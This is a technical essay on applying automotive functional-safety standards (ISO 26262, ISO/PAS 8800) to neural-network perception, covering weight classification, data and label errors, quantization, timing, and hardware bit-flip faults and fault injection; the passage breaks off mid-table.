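ISO 26262 does not mention neural networks, so engineers have to classify a network's weights as code, configuration data or calibration data, which are categories ISO wrote for other things.

Configuration data is the category that fits a network's weights least well. ISO 26262 defines it as data that engineers assign when they build the software and that controls the build, such as a setting that selects one of several versions of the source code. Weights don't select source code. Some compilers produce different code for different weights, for instance by leaving out multiplications by zero, but the remaining weights are still in the running program.

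A trained network's weights fit the definition of calibration data much better. ISO defines calibration data as data that engineers apply as parameter values after the software is built. Its examples are an engine's idle speed and its characteristic diagram, a table of numbers that the engine software looks up as it runs. Weights that the perception computer loads from a file play a similar role.

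If weights are calibration data, the company can review and test the arithmetic code by ordinary Part 6 methods and apply separate rules to the weights. Under Part 6, calibration data is an input to unit verification, and the final tests should cover its range. This works for an idle speed, because an engineer can set limits of, for example, 600 and 1,000 revolutions per minute and test both, but it does not work for a network. Every weight can be within its permitted range while the network fails to detect anyone in the road, as a network with random weights would. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values of 20 million weights would take 2^20,000,000 tests.

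The company could therefore satisfy the rules for calibration data and learn almost nothing about pedestrians. Those rules assume that the code determines what the software does and the data adjusts it, whereas a network's behavior depends more on its training data than on its code.

If weights are code, all of ISO 26262 Part 6 applies to them, including inspection and code coverage, and the company has to justify a substitute method in nearly every case. A processor doesn't execute weights, which is a reason not to treat them as code. But they determine whether the shuttle detects a person, as if-statements would in a hand-written detector.

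The file that holds a network's weights often also contains a list of operations, which the inference software (the software that runs the trained network) reads and carries out one by one. Under ISO's definition, calibration data contains no "executable or interpretable code", and a list of operations looks very much like interpretable code. So the weights might be calibration data while the file that holds them is not.

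*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) treats the frozen network, including its weights, as an output of unit design under Part 6. Collecting and labelling data, training the network and measuring it against targets all become part of implementing the unit. The paper's example is LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings.

This is the most sensible reading, because testing the code without its weights does not establish what the shuttle will detect. Under this reading, if the company retrains the shuttle's network to recognise electric scooters, it has a new unit and must verify it again. If the weights were calibration data, the company might argue that the software had not changed and repeat only a few checks. A network that kept learning in traffic would never be frozen, so it could not meet the requirement.

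The drawback is that Part 6 favours small, simple units, while a network treated as one unit contains millions of parameters with no divisions that an engineer would recognise.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

While the revision of ISO 26262 continues, the main guidance for networks comes from ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover AI that malfunctions and ISO 21448 to cover AI that performs too poorly. ISO's August 2024 draft listed Part 4 (systems), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes) as the parts of ISO 26262 being adapted, but the published introduction refers only to the whole series.

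Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 against the needs of machine learning. In the draft, it consists of guidance on Part 4 and a longer adaptation of Part 6. Annex F covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. The choice of unit matters because Part 6 applies its tests to units. If the whole network is one unit, engineers test whether it finds pedestrians. If each type of layer is a unit, they can test thoroughly whether the layer multiplies correctly, but they still need a higher-level test of pedestrian detection.

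Under Clause 11, engineers specify, design, build, verify, validate and maintain a dataset much as they would software. The clause also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset. Clause 15 covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to train and evaluate networks.

The annexes are informative, so they offer guidance and do not set requirements. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document focuses instead on helping each project argue that its own AI is safe. Two companies with similar networks could therefore present quite different arguments, and the result will depend partly on how strict their assessors are.

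ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes hazard and risk analysis from its scope and refers engineers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and standards for specific applications such as ISO/TS 5083, so it does not correct the risk table. If analysts rate obstacle detection in the roadworks truck as QM because a person on foot can step aside, that rating stands under ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is more general and covers other industries as well. It deals with AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing standards apply to them. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many of the ideas in TR 5469 for road vehicles but does not use its classes.

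TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements either. Nemko, a certification company, describes it as a foundation for a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, engineers are to use Part 1 of TS 22440 together with existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement ISO 26262. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

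### Should an ASIL D function use a network at all?

Some engineers think such standards are a mistake. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Chambers (2025) called the effort fruitless because nobody fully understands how these networks work. Chambers, who had worked in the field for 50 years, thought the most effective way to reach ASIL D was to remove the network.

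He was replying to Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Kindermann accepted that engineers who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why, but he thought they might one day have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest narrowing this disagreement by requiring a company to ask, before it trains anything, whether a conventional program could meet the safety requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a network, because no one can fully specify what makes an object a pedestrian. But engineers can specify "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" and build it with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing. If the shuttle brakes for every obstacle, it also brakes for every pedestrian that those sensors pick up.

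The network can then improve the driving without the whole safety requirement depending on it. For example, it might predict that a person at the kerb is about to step out. The drawback is that the shuttle also stops for cardboard boxes, which passengers and following drivers may not tolerate at higher speeds. Nor can even a car with good brakes stop within ten metres from 50 km/h. So the advice suits a slow shuttle much better than a robotaxi on a main road, where engineers will still have to look for faults in the network and the software around it.

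### Bugs in frameworks and libraries

Salay and colleagues observe that machine learning introduces new kinds of fault but no new kind of failure. Whatever the fault, the component gives an incorrect output for some input. Engineers can therefore learn little about the fault from a missed pedestrian, and they need different tests for different faults.

Developers train networks with large software frameworks, most of which were not written to ISO 26262. A bug in a framework may let training finish but produce a network that performs slightly worse at dusk. Under Part 8 of the standard, engineers judge whether a tool could introduce a fault and how likely they are to notice it. A training framework clearly could introduce one, and the chance of noticing a fault like this depends on whether later tests include enough driving at dusk.

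The inference library is a different case because it runs in the vehicle. If a company uses an existing library unmodified and that library was not developed to ISO 26262, Part 6 requires the company to qualify it as a software component.

Engineers can look for bugs by running the same network on the same images in two independently written frameworks. If one gives a pedestrian a score of 0.93 and the other gives 0.41, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers can also compare the values at each stage of processing. A common mistake is to train a network on images that store colours in the order red, green, blue and then feed it camera images that store them as blue, green, red. The network still finds many objects, so the average score may not look alarming, but comparing the values entering its first layer exposes the mistake immediately. The method misses any bug that both frameworks share.

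Mutation testing measures how well tests catch faults. Engineers insert small faults into the code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and count how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 150 of 200 faulty versions, the score is 75%, and the other 50 show where the tests are weak.

Testing for software faults is simple for inference code but takes much more computation for training code. Salay and colleagues note that training twice on the same data can produce different networks. Suppose ten correct training runs give detection rates between 94.7% and 95.3%. A faulty version that scores 94.9% falls within that range, so its score doesn't reveal the fault. Engineers would have to train each version several times and compare the averages, and ten runs for each of 200 faults would mean 2,000 training runs. They can reduce the computation by training smaller networks, but may then miss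 faults that appear only at full size.

### Wrong labels

Mistakes in the data can do as much harm as mistakes in the code. People labelling the training images mark a cyclist as a "pedestrian" or overlook someone half hidden behind a van. Salay and Czarnecki also describe data faults that can occur when every label is correct. The camera used for training may have pointed in a slightly different direction from the vehicle's camera, or the city may have changed since the images were recorded.

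They recommend writing requirements for the dataset and checking the data against them. Some checks can be automatic, such as their suggested rule that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This rule would flag a lamp post that an annotator had labelled as a pedestrian, but it would also flag a tall man carrying a child on his shoulders, so a person should look at each flagged label before anyone deletes it.

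Engineers can estimate the remaining errors by checking a random sample of labels. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a set of a million labels, that still allows almost 10,000 mistakes. A random sample is also likely to miss rare groups. If 200 of the million labels show people in wheelchairs, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them only about 6% of the time. The engineers have to check that group separately, and it is small enough to check every label.

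Errors in the test set are dangerous because they can hide a network's failures. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 pedestrians, and the annotators overlooked the 100 who were hardest to see. The network misses those 100 and 10 others. The test records only 10 misses among 9,900 labelled people, or 0.1%. The true rate is 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%, about 11 times as high. Automatic checks of the labels can't find this mistake, since the missing people have no labels to check. A comparison with lidar recordings, or a second annotator who works without seeing the first one's boxes, is more likely to find it.

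### Rounding on the way to the vehicle

Developers usually change a trained network before installing it in a vehicle. They often train with 32-bit numbers and then convert the weights to 8-bit integers, so that the vehicle's computer can run the network faster and with less power. An 8-bit integer has only 256 values, so conversion rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −1 and 1, and the conversion spreads 255 values evenly over that range. The values are about 0.008 apart, so no weight changes by more than 0.004. If a single weight in the layer is 8, the range has to stretch from −8 to 8 and the spacing grows to 0.063. Every weight between about −0.03 and 0.03 then becomes 0, which can erase much of what the layer learned.

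A programming mistake in the conversion can cause a larger error than the rounding itself. For example, a network might sum 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, with the original spacing of 0.008. Correct rounding moves some weights up and others down, so the errors largely cancel and the sum is typically off by about 0.07. If the program always rounds down, the errors add up to about 3.9, more than 50 times as much.

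Part 6 already lists a suitable test, the back-to-back comparison, in which engineers give a model and the code generated from it the same inputs and compare the outputs. Salay and Czarnecki judged that this test did not apply to machine learning, but the experts in the Swedish interviews thought it could, with additional requirements on the test cases and on sensitivity. The experts' view suits current practice better, because after conversion developers have a trained version and a deployed version of the same network to compare.

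The outputs won't match exactly, even without a fault. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Engineers therefore need a tolerance based on what the vehicle would do differently. It should usually allow a box to move by one pixel, but not a pedestrian to disappear from the list.

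They should also compare the two versions pedestrian by pedestrian. If each version misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, both detect 98%, but they could be missing entirely different people. The conversion would then have created 200 new failures without changing the average.

If engineers test a unit on something other than the target hardware, Part 6 requires them to analyse the differences and plan further tests on the target to make up for them. For a network, that means running the final comparison on the vehicle's own computer, with its own inference library. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 also has guidance on showing that AI is safe in the environment where it will run.

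### Right answers that come too late

A correct object list can still cause a crash if it arrives late. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If perception runs 0.3 seconds behind, the planning software places every pedestrian where they were, relative to the shuttle, before it travelled those 2.5 metres.

Most networks perform the same number of operations on every image, so their running time varies less than that of much conventional software. The running time of the steps around them can vary a great deal. A detector often proposes several boxes for one person, and a later step compares boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. If a quiet street produces 100 boxes and a crowded crossing produces 1,000, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 499,500. A simple version of that step then takes about a hundred times as long, so the shuttle's perception is slowest when there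 are the most people to avoid.

Part 6 requires an upper estimate of execution time, memory use and communication, so average times are of little use. Engineers need to measure on the vehicle's computer, with crowded scenes and every other program running, since programs that share a processor or memory can slow each other down. They can also cap the number of detection boxes, provided they check that the cap doesn't discard boxes around real people.

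Measurements can miss the worst case, so the vehicle also needs a timing check while it drives. Part 6 mentions monitoring of execution time and an external watchdog, a separate circuit or program that reacts if a signal fails to arrive in time. The perception computer can also stamp each object list with the time the camera took the image, so that the planner can reject a list that is too old and slow the vehicle. Without that stamp, a watchdog that only checks for regular messages would not detect a computer that keeps resending its last list.

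### Hazards and attacks in one analysis

Someone could cause several of these faults on purpose, for example by adding mislabelled images to a training set. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a workflow for analysing accidents and attacks together. It combines the HARA of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. A TARA rates how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is.

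Analysts define the system once for both analyses. They then list its functions and the assets an attacker might target, identify hazards and threats, and rate them. Finally, they write safety goals for the hazards and decide how to treat each threat. The example is a perception module in a level 3 or 4 vehicle, which turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene. Pavlitska and colleagues examine five limitations of its network:

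| Limitation | Hazard | Example of a threat | Risk from that threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker places an unfamiliar object in the road | High |
| Heavy computation | The output arrives too late to brake or steer | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium |
| Poor explainability | Engineers overlook ways in which the network fails | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
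| Implausible outputs | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | An object with an unrealistic shape misleads the network | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

They rated five threats high, three medium and one low. The high ones include poisoning the training data, which they considered easy to do. They concluded that generalisation and robustness are critical for both safety and security, while implausible outputs matter more for security.

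Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or other experts. They rate implausible outputs C2 because a driver could possibly regain control, but rate crafted inputs C3 because a level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on. In a driverless vehicle, the same reasoning would make both C3. Implausible outputs therefore look less serious for safety partly because their rating assumes a driver.

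The analysis also uses a HARA beyond its intended purpose. Poor generalisation is a functional insufficiency, which belongs under ISO 21448, and a company can't use an ASIL to work out how many more images of snow the network needs. Poor explainability is more an obstacle for engineers than a hazard on the road.

For software faults, the main gap is in the list of assets. Pavlitska and colleagues name the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the training and update pipeline, but exclude all three because the network's limitations don't directly affect them. Framework bugs, conversion errors and wrong labels arise in these assets, as does the poisoned data that they rate as a high risk. A company could put the three assets back and keep the rest of the workflow. The same dataset check might then catch both cyclists mislabeled by accident and those mislabeled by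 an attacker, although an attacker who knows the check can choose images that pass it.

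## How a hardware fault changes a network's output

A faulty chip in the vehicle can corrupt one of a network's values and make the network miss a pedestrian, even if the code is correct, the training data is well labelled and the conversion to 8-bit numbers was done carefully. Most such faults do no harm. The damage depends mainly on which bit changes and how often the network uses the wrong value.

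### From a physical cause to a wrong value

A neutron that strikes a memory cell can release enough charge to flip the bit stored there. If it strikes a logic circuit, it causes a brief pulse, which matters only if a register stores the signal at that moment. A drop in supply voltage slows the transistors, so a register may store a sum before the adder has finished calculating it. Ageing also slows transistors, and may at first cause errors only when the chip is hot. A chip with a manufacturing defect can pass the factory's tests and then corrupt results only for certain data. Operators of large data centres, including Meta and Google, have reported that defects cause silent corruption in about one processor per thousand.

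The effect depends on where the fault occurs. A flipped bit in memory changes a stored weight. A flipped bit in an arithmetic unit changes a product or a sum, which changes an activation, one of the values that a network calculates from an image and passes from layer to layer. A flipped bit in control logic can change an address, so that the chip reads the wrong weight, writes a correct result to the wrong place or crashes. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 200 silent corruptions in language models and found that 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses.

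### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary), which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the first exponent bit changes the exponent to 254 (11111110) and the value to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, the value of the shuttle's corrupted weight. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

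The direction of the flip also matters. The top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Changing it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or produces infinity or an invalid number if the magnitude was between 1 and 2. In one run, Chai and colleagues saw this flip turn 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. For numbers of magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero. That usually does much less harm, because it is like losing one connection among millions.

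Integers have no exponent, so a single bit flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128. The sign bit counts for −128 and the other bits for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. For example, 64 is 01000000, and flipping its sign bit gives 64 − 128 = −64.

The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.5 in four common formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Value after the worst single flip | Change if the lowest bit flips |
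|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 5 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| 8-bit integer, for weights from −1 to 1 | None | −0.5 | 0.008 |

The range of a number format matters more than its length. Bfloat16 is half as long as the 32-bit floating-point format but just as vulnerable to huge errors, because it has the same number of exponent bits. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, in which the decimal point never moves. The format with 21 bits for whole numbers, whose top bit is worth about a million, had 260 times the silent-corruption rate of the format with five, whose top bit is worth 16.

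A single bit flip can still cause a large error in an 8-bit network. If one large weight stretches a layer's range to between −8 and 8, as in the earlier rounding example, flipping the sign bit of any weight in that layer changes it by about 8. The size of one integer step is usually stored as a floating-point number, and a single flip in that number can corrupt the whole layer. Chips also commonly add up 8-bit products in 32-bit registers, where flipping one of the top bits changes the sum by far more than 128.

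### Why most errors disappear

Rounding removes the smallest errors. If a fault adds 0.00000006 to an activation and the next step rounds the activation to the nearest 0.008, the error almost always vanishes.

ReLU, the step in many networks that sets negative values to zero, removes some errors. A fault that changes −3 to −1, or even to −10³⁸, has no effect after this step. Max pooling keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values, so in a group of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, changing the 0.3 to 0.6 makes no difference. At the end, a classifier reports the class with the highest score. If "pedestrian" scores 7 and "cyclist" scores 3, an error of 1 doesn't change the answer.

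ReLU passes a large positive error on unchanged, and max pooling selects it. Li and colleagues found that more than 80% of the errors that pushed an activation far from its correct value changed the network's answer.

Some networks output quantities instead of choosing a class. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving network whose last layers calculate distances and speeds as weighted sums. A weighted sum has no step that discards an error, so if a fault changes the distance to the car ahead from 20 metres to 26, the planning software receives 26.

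### How one error becomes many

Vision networks slide small filters across the whole image. If a filter is applied at every point of a 200 × 200 grid, each of its weights is used in 40,000 calculations per image, so one wrong weight disturbs the filter's output everywhere. A wrong activation affects fewer values. If the next layer has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 points, the activation affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 values there.

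Normalisation can both limit an error and spread it. Many networks rescale a group of activations so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If a fault makes one of 1,024 activations enormous, rescaling reduces it to about 32, however large it was. But the other 1,023 all end up close to −0.03, so almost all the information they carried is lost.

In transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision systems, errors can also spread through a step called attention. In a vision transformer, attention updates each patch of the image with a weighted average of all the patches. A formula called softmax turns scores into the weights, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 become 58%, 21% and 21%. If a fault raises the last score to 20, that patch gets nearly all the weight. One corrupted patch can therefore replace the information in many others. An error that makes the score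 very low does less damage, because the average leaves out only that patch.

### How long the error lasts

A transient fault can cause a lasting error if it flips a bit in a stored weight, because the network uses that weight for every image until something rewrites it. At 20 images a second, that is 72,000 images in an hour. A flipped bit in an activation normally affects only one image, during which the shuttle travels about 0.4 metres at 30 km/h, because the network computes new activations for each image. The error can last longer if the network carries information forward from one image to the next.

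Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, produced such errors by firing 160-nanosecond magnetic pulses at a small commercial vision chip. They tested three image classifiers, with 256 pulses for each combination of network and timing. At a sensitive spot on the chip, between 18% and 31% of pulses cut accuracy from over 70% to under 5%, where it stayed until they reloaded the network. This happened even with pulses fired while the chip was idle, so checking the weights only at start-up would not have caught the error.

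The chip reported no error in these cases. In some of them the output scores also stayed within their normal range, although the network had lost most of its ability to classify. Another 12% to 40% of pulses made the chip hang, which is much easier to notice. Kučerák and colleagues chose the spot because pulses there often caused faults, so the percentages don't predict how often a chip on the road would fail.

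A permanent fault affects every calculation that passes through the damaged part. If one of a chip's 1,024 multipliers is faulty, roughly one product in a thousand may be wrong on every image. Whether a given product is wrong depends on the data. If the wire for the top exponent bit is stuck at 0, numbers between −2 and 2 don't change, because that bit is already 0. If the wire is stuck at 1, almost all of those numbers become enormous. A stuck wire for a low fraction bit might go unnoticed for the life of the vehicle.

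### Image classifiers and automotive chips

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017) was one of the first large studies of these effects. Li, Hari and colleagues simulated chips designed for neural networks and flipped single bits while the chips ran four image classifiers. They counted a flip as a silent corruption when it changed the top-ranked class, as when a network classified a truck as a bird.

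Li and colleagues found that only the high-order bits were vulnerable. Faults in the small memories that hold values for reuse were especially harmful, because the chip reads each wrong value many times. These memories could raise a chip's failure rate more than a hundredfold. For one chip design, the researchers estimated that the failure rate without protection exceeded the ASIL D target of 10 FIT by orders of magnitude.

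The chipmaker Nvidia (2021) presented tests that exposed its hardware to neutron beams equivalent to 2,000 years of natural radiation. Silent corruptions occurred when error correction was off in both the main memory and the on-chip memory, but not when it was on in both. Error-correcting memory can't repair a wrong result from a damaged multiplier, however. Nvidia tested permanent faults separately and concluded that object detection networks were vulnerable to them.

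Beam tests also show that single flipped bits are too simple a model of real faults. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) examined YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. More complex, realistic faults produced wrong detections at 8.66 times the rate of single flips, which was very close to the rate measured in the beam. One likely reason is that many calculations on a graphics processor share the same circuits, so one particle can corrupt many values at once.

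### Transformers

Chai and colleagues ran six language models, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, on an Nvidia graphics processor and flipped bits in its registers during the calculations. On average, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different output with one flip per run, and 85.6% did with eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a different output, eight flips would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸ ≈ 86% of runs. The faults therefore seem to have acted almost independently, with little sign of a threshold beyond which failures suddenly become much more likely.

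For most bit positions, a flip crashed the run far more often than it silently changed the output. Flipping one of the low-order bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs but typically crashed 10% to 20% of them, probably because some registers hold addresses, which even a small change can make invalid. The top exponent bit was the exception, and flipping it silently changed the output in about 24% of runs for two of the three model families. Flipping the sign bit next to it did much less harm.

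Chai and colleagues also measured how often an error in each part of a model reached the output. The rate was generally below 2% for normalisation layers and about 3% to 6% for attention layers. It exceeded 18% for one model in the final layer, which scores the possible next words. After that layer, almost no steps remain that could remove an error. The measure is strict, because any changed word counts as a corruption even if the meaning stays the same.

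Flipping a single bit can cause serious damage even when weights are stored as small integers. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used search algorithms to find harmful bits in the 8-bit weights of three language models, as an attacker might, and flipped them one at a time. For one model, 62 of the 64 bits that one algorithm selected each cut accuracy by at least half. For another model, the most damaging selection contained only three such bits. Flips at the same positions also damaged vision-language models built on these language models to answer questions about images.

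Accuracy understated some of this damage. In a third model, for nearly all the bits that one algorithm selected, a flip reduced accuracy by less than half. But the intact model answered only 47% of the four-option test questions correctly, and guessing would still have scored 25%, a relative loss of 47%. For most of these bits, a flip made a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text more than 100 times worse. Many flips also made a model give the same output to most inputs, often just a blank or a new line.

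Wang and colleagues searched for harmful bits, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of random faults. But they show that the average effect of a bit flip can be a poor predictor of the worst effect.

### Complete driving systems

Zhao and colleagues tested a network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system at SAE level 2. The network turns camera images and other sensor data into lane positions, the distance to the car ahead and a planned path. The researchers connected openpilot to a driving simulator and ran simulations of up to 60 seconds each. They flipped two bits in the network's weights rather than one, because ordinary error correction repairs single flips.

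| Bits and timing | Too close to the car ahead | Leaves the lane | Hits the car ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits, dangerous moment | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The selected bits were those that most distorted the planned path, mostly exponent or sign bits. The dangerous moments included times when the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. Faults that steered the car to the right created a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves even an attentive driver very little time to react.

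The comparison with random flips, which look almost harmless, is weaker than it seems. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random tests, and Chai and colleagues found that flipping a sign bit does much less damage than flipping the top exponent bit. Truly random flips would occasionally hit that exponent bit. A modest number of random runs is also unlikely to include the most damaging of the more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits.

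A fault outside the network may be worse still. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) tested a system with separate stages for perception, planning and control on the kind of small computer that a vehicle might carry. One, three or five bits were flipped in each stage during simulated drives. Perception faults generally reduced the success rate least and control faults most. A control error goes straight to the steering or brakes, whereas the next camera image can correct a brief perception error a tenth of a second later. The next image can't correct the error if the perception fault is in a stored weight.

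### Why "naturally fault tolerant" is only partly true

Engineers often describe neural networks as naturally fault tolerant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give two reasons in *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2023): small errors rarely change which class a network chooses, and the functions between layers filter out many errors. Measurements partly support this. In the studies that Li and colleagues compiled in 2025, the share of transient faults that changed a vision or driving network's output was mostly between one in 1,100 and one in 60.

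A chip with many faults can miss its safety target even if few of them change the network's output. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 5,000 transient faults per billion hours. If 1.6% of them change the output, the failure rate is 80 FIT (failures per billion hours). If 0.3% do, it is 15 FIT, which still exceeds the ASIL D target of 10. The network's natural tolerance to faults reduces the protection the chip needs but may not remove the need for it.

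The share also depends on what researchers count. A fault that makes a classifier label a lorry as a bus counts as a corruption, though the vehicle would brake for either. A classification test doesn't detect a fault that moves a pedestrian's position by a metre without changing the label, yet the planner may then steer too close. Many studies also flip bits only in weights and activations. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) does this and explicitly leaves out faults in control logic, which the network can't filter out if they crash the computer it runs on.

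### A mathematical limit on the damage

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible faults and images. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) derive a limit on how much faults can change a network's output, and this limit holds for every input. They treat each neuron, the unit that calculates one activation, as a component that can fail independently, either by stopping and sending 0 or by sending an arbitrary value.

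Suppose a network is accurate to within ε′ and the application needs accuracy only to within ε. The margin for faults is ε − ε′. In a network with a single layer of neurons, each between 0 and 1, a neuron that stops changes the output by at most its own output weight. If the largest weight is *w*, the network can therefore lose any *n* neurons as long as

n ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

With a margin of 0.1 and a largest weight of 0.02, it can lose any five.

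In a deeper network, later layers can amplify the error. For a network with *L* layers, the change in the output is at most

F = C × Σ fₗ × K^(L−l) × w_out × Π (Nₖ − fₖ) wₖ

The sum covers every layer *l* from 1 to *L*, and the product covers every layer *k* after *l*. fₗ is the number of failed neurons in layer *l*, Nₖ is the number of neurons in layer *k*, and wₖ is the largest weight leading into layer *k*. The largest weight leading to the output is w_out. *K* is the steepest slope of the function each neuron applies, and *C* is the largest value a failed neuron can send. If F is no greater than ε − ε′, the output stays accurate enough whichever fₗ neurons fail in each layer. Engineers can calculate this from the network's structure and weights, without running tests.

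The guarantee requires *C* to be finite. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if a failed neuron can send any value, no network can tolerate even one such failure. Their neurons use activation functions with a maximum output, which ReLU lacks. On a chip with 32-bit floating-point numbers, *C* could be as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸, which makes the limit useless unless engineers clip the values.

The limit is also extremely loose for large networks. For example, a network might have 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, no weight larger than 0.1, and the standard S-shaped function, whose steepest slope is 0.25. If one neuron in the first layer stops, each later layer can multiply the error by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 25. After nine layers and the output weight, F is 0.1 × 25⁹, or about 380 billion. But the output can't change by more than 100, because it is a sum of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, each multiplied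 by at most 0.1.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that the limit is exact in the worst case, where the failed neurons have the largest weights and all the errors add up. That case can't occur in this example, because the neurons reach their maximum output long before the error gets that large. The limit becomes useful if every weight is at most 0.004. The error then no longer grows from layer to layer, and the lost neuron changes the output by at most 0.004. But a trained network can easily have a few larger weights, and the formula uses the largest weight in place of all the others.

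A follow-up paper, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019), replaces the worst case with small numbers of random failures, which more closely resemble random hardware faults. It also assumes that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly, so that others can partly make up for a lost one. The result covers only neurons or weights that stop working, not a flipped exponent bit that makes a weight enormous.

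## Measuring fault tolerance by injecting faults into networks and vehicles

The mathematical limit on the damage a fault can cause is too loose for most large networks, so engineers usually measure fault tolerance by experiment. In fault injection, they deliberately put a fault into the system, run it and see what changes. A planned series of these runs is called a campaign.

### One run, step by step

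To measure how often a flipped bit makes the shuttle's network miss a pedestrian, engineers first choose a fault model, which is the kind of fault to imitate. A single flipped bit imitates a particle strike, and a bit stuck at 0 or 1 imitates a broken wire. They then choose, usually at random, a place for the fault, such as the sign bit of one weight in the fourth layer, and a time, such as the twelfth image of a recording.

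Next they run the network without the fault and save its output. This is the golden run. They run it again with the fault and compare the two outputs:

| Outcome | What the engineers see |
|---|---|
| Masked | The output matches the golden run |
| Detected | A safety mechanism, such as error-correcting memory, reports or repairs the error |
| Crash or hang | The program stops or never finishes |
| Silent data corruption | The output differs and nothing raises an alarm |

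*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) divides silent corruption further. Corruption is safe if it changes only the network's confidence, such as lowering a pedestrian's score from 0.93 to 0.88, and critical if it changes the network's answer, such as removing the pedestrian from the object list.

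Researchers define critical faults differently. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) counts a fault as critical if it changes the network's top-ranked class from that of the fault-free run, even if the change corrects a wrong answer. Colucci and colleagues count only faults that lower accuracy over a whole test set by a chosen amount, such as 5%. Neither rule suits the shuttle very well. Its engineers would do better to check whether a fault makes the network miss or misplace a pedestrian within braking distance.

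### From particle beam to software model

Engineers can inject faults at several levels:

| Level | What changes | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
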